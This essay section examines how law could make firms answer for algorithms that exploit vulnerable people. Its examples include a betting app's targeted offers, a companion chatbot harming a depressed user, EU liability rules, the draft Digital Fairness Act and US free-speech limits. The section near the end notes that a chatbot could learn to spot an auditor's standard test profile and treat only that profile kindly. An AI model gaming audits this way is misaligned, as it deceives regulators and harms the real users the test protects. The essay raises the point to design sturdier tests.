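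The original test requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally and record how likely each one was, so that profits can be estimated at prices the seller didn't charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by assuming the worst about untried prices, so a seller that never charges $3.00 can still pass. The paper also shows that a guilty seller can pass, because the auditor knows only a range for the seller's costs, and an algorithm can look competitive if its costs might be higher than they are. In the two-seller example, 60 cents would be the best price for a seller whose cost was about 26 cents. The auditor then has to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market, which brings back some of the argument the test was supposed to avoid.

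This test can't simply be copied for exploitation. Hartline and colleagues build in the principle that optimizing is not collusion, but in the betting app the optimizing is the problem. The app's model may already send the offers that raise deposits most, so its regret would be close to zero. A counterpart would have to replace the seller's profit with the customer's interest:

customer's regret = max over σ of the average of [w(σ(a)) − w(a)]

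Here a is what the model did, and w is how well the customer fares by her own standards. If withholding every late offer from losing customers would leave them $6 better off per offer, their regret is at least $6 per offer.

To calculate this, an auditor needs the firm's decision records, including some nights on which it withheld offers at random. The hardest part is w. Just as a seller can look innocent if its unknown costs might be high, the betting firm can look innocent if its customers might enjoy betting at 1 a.m. enough to accept losing $300. Limits that customers set for themselves on a calm afternoon would narrow the range of plausible values for w.

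Even so, the approach has two features worth copying. A firm can pass the test regardless of what its rivals do, so it can't use the excuse that a competitor would have taken the same gambler's money. The test is also based on what a system did in use, not what anyone intended, so it suits a policy that nobody chose.

### The new European product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) already eases a claimant's burden of proof in some cases. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and it defines products to include software, AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

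A woman with a history of depression might talk to a companion chatbot every night for six months. It discourages her from seeing friends, her condition worsens, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a severe episode. She needs only a plausible claim for a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and her transcripts and medical records may provide one. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company can also request relevant evidence from her. According to the directive's explanatory notes, disclosure can include new documents compiled from data the defendant already has. A court might therefore order a breakdown of how the chatbot treated depressed users, even if the company had never made one.

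She still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the court must make certain presumptions in her favour:

| What she shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect |
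| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes such an injury | The causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The company can rebut any of these. The last row matters most for learned systems, because the explanatory notes give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

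The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. The notes describe this as certified harm that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment, so ordinary sadness after an evening of bleak videos wouldn't qualify. Financial loss alone doesn't count either, so most of the betting app's customers couldn't use the directive to recover their deposits. A customer whose gambling disorder had worsened might have a stronger claim, because the directive covers financial losses that result from an injury. He would have to persuade the court that his later losses came from the worsening and not from the disorder he already had.

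Companies will also have good defences. According to the notes, information isn't a product, and a chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is only information. A claimant would answer that her complaint is about the software that chose the reply. A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the relevant time couldn't have revealed the defect, though some countries may not allow this defence. It can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after launch if the defect came from software updates under its control.

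Critics of the presumptions worry that the last one could replace the ordinary standard of proof in most AI cases, because neural networks are nearly always difficult to explain. A claimant might then need to show only that a defect was likely. But in many countries a court has to be convinced of a fact before it finds for a claimant, and a gambler or a chatbot user has little chance of convincing it about a model she can't inspect. It seems fair to give her a lower threshold, provided the company has a real chance to answer with its own data.

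The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of the gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those for financial loss where national law allowed them. If a company had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Gamblers who lose money but don't become ill therefore depend on national law and consumer protection law.

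### Make the firm prove the outcome

Lauren Willis, the legal scholar who warned that firms can't monitor every version of personalised marketing, would require firms to prove that they meet a standard for results. In "Performance-Based Consumer Law" (2015), she suggests measures such as the share of customers who understand a product's main costs or for whom the product is suitable. She compares consumer protection with pollution control, where a regulator can tell a factory which filter to install, or can limit its emissions and let it decide how to comply. Disclosure rules, like filter requirements, prescribe a method, and a firm can print every required warning and still design its product so that customers misunderstand it.

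"Deception by Design" (2020) applies similar reasoning to digital marketing. Willis would require firms to market fairly by design, using the experimental tools they now use to raise sales. This answers the defence that nobody knew what the optimizer had learned, because the firm would have promised a result and failed to deliver it.

Suppose a regulator required that at least 90% of the betting app's customers stay within a monthly limit they had set. If 97% of ordinary customers do so but only 55% of those who chase losses, the overall figure is about 96% and the firm passes easily. The standard would have to apply separately to people who chase losses. The firm might then comply by refusing to serve them. That could be the right result for a betting company, but a lender or a mental health app that did the same would be turning away people who need help.

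The main objection to the 90% standard is that somebody has to choose the number, and any choice will be partly arbitrary. A standard of 100% would make the firm responsible for every customer's bad night, and a much lower one would excuse real exploitation. But speed limits and pollution limits are also partly arbitrary, and a specific number gives a firm a target, which a vague ban on exploitation doesn't.

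### The Digital Fairness Act

European campaigners wanted some of these ideas in the EU's next consumer law. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for fairness by design to become part of traders' professional diligence. EDRi, a digital rights network, went further in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). It proposed that the law presume addictive design to be unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling, and require strong justification for other high-risk features. Companies would then have to justify their designs before anyone had proved harm.

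The Commission published its proposal on November 11, 2026. European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The draft would make several things easier to prove:

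- *The decision.* Continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could then act against a chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking, without having to find a purchase.
- *The vulnerability.* The protected group would include people in a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". That could cover someone who has lost heavily since dinner, though a court would have to decide how heavily.
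- *The manipulation.* The ban on interfaces that deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour would bind every trader with an online interface, including a betting firm. The Digital Services Act's version covers only platforms and has a large exception.
- *The unfairness.* Breaking any of the specific digital duties would automatically be unfair, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove separately that it distorted anyone's behaviour.

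These provisions shorten the list of things that a regulator has to prove, but they appear to leave the regulator to prove them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, writes that the draft law would require companies to let users switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". "Reasonably foreseen" would cover a feature that nobody meant to be addictive. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this draft and the KIDS Act, a children's safety proposal from two months earlier, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

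An off switch is a weak remedy for people who struggle to stop. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered but rejected turning addictive features off by default for everyone, partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. She also worries that companies will cite the switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation. The legal text should at least specify that offering a switch proves nothing about how the system treats people who leave the feature on.

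The Commission also left out a rule that would have fit the case of the betting app. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the draft bans profiled advertisements only if they target minors or use sensitive data. A related article bans harmful personalised prices only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders don't have to process extra data to find out, so a firm that has never checked would be safest.

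The technology industry objects that another part of the draft creates the opposite incentive. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement from the trade association CCIA, says that the wider definition of vulnerability includes addiction and financial distress that companies should reasonably foresee. It argues that this could force companies to monitor people and process sensitive information. The worry is reasonable. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, describes a similar problem, in which the AI Act encourages companies to test their systems for bias with sensitive data but privacy law may give them no valid basis for using it. A law that makes firms prove how they treat vulnerable people would have to say which data they may use for this and forbid using it for anything else.

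Companies also dispute the need for a new law. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry group, cites the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which found that the evidence was not robust enough. But the Board gave that opinion in October 2024, on an earlier review of consumer law. The later impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much of people's screen time one considers wasted.

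### False alarms and proof of a negative

Any test that shifts a burden onto firms will sometimes flag innocent ones. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 firms, of which 50 exploit vulnerable customers, and the screen flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the rest. It flags 40 guilty firms and 95 innocent ones, so about 70% of the flagged firms are innocent. If flagged firms only have to produce their records and explain them, at a cost of perhaps $20,000 each, the 95 innocent firms spend $1.9 million in total. If they lose unless they can prove their innocence, innocent firms without good data will pay for harm they didn't cause.

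No firm can prove that its system exploits nobody. If an auditor checks one conversation from each of 300 vulnerable users and finds none harmful, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful conversations is below about 1%. A small company with 40 such users could show only that the rate is below about 7%. A law that shifts the burden of proof to firms therefore has to set a tolerable rate, and should probably let small firms pool their results or use a shared test.

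Some companies would respond by dropping personalisation altogether, including the kind that protects people. Sky Betting's system for withholding marketing from high-risk gamblers, for example, relied on personal data. A company that has to prove its chatbot never harms a distressed user could easily just end the conversation as soon as anyone mentions distress, yet some people confide in chatbots because they can't afford therapy. Regulators could discourage this by also measuring what happens to the people a system turns away.

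### When the defendant is a speaker

In the United States, the First Amendment limits a legislature's power to make speakers prove that their speech is lawful. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California procedure that made veterans prove they didn't advocate overthrowing the government to get a tax exemption. The Court reasoned that people who have to prove their speech is lawful will avoid lawful speech that comes close to being unlawful. A statute that made a platform prove its news feed rankings harmless could be challenged on the same ground, at least if courts treat the rankings as the platform's speech.

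Commercial offers are different because the law already imposes a duty to produce proof about some commercial speech. For half a century, the FTC has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and in *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015) a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a juice company to have at least one clinical trial before claiming that its products treat disease. The betting app's offers are also commercial speech, but they make few factual claims for the firm to prove. A state would be on firmer ground if it regulated the decision to target someone who is losing, regardless of the offer's wording.

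Shifting only the burden of production reduces the constitutional risk, since a court can order a firm to hand over records without presuming that anyone's speech is harmful. It also fits the remedy better. An innocent firm loses little by having to justify its policy before a court orders it to stop. Mistaken fines and punitive damages do more harm, so the claimant should keep the burden of persuasion for those.

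### Passing without being safe

A firm that must pass a test has reason to train its system to pass it. A chatbot could learn to recognise the auditor's standard test profile of a depressed user and treat that user kindly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* uses live data, which makes this harder because the system would have to behave well with real customers to pass. Willis's outcome standards have the same advantage if independent testers choose the customers. The draft Digital Fairness Act would also ban conduct that undermines compliance with its digital rules, according to Sibony and colleagues.

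If the law shifts the burden only when the claimant can point to a pattern in the logs, the easiest way for a firm to protect itself is to keep no logs. The Product Liability Directive's presumption of a defect doesn't fully solve this, because it applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has. A better rule would require firms above a certain size to keep a minimum evidence file, and let a court presume the missing facts against a firm that didn't keep one. For example, if the betting firm had deleted its record of who received which offer, the court could presume that the offers went mainly to people who were losing. The firm could still rebut this with any remaining evidence, and its customers would still have to prove their losses.
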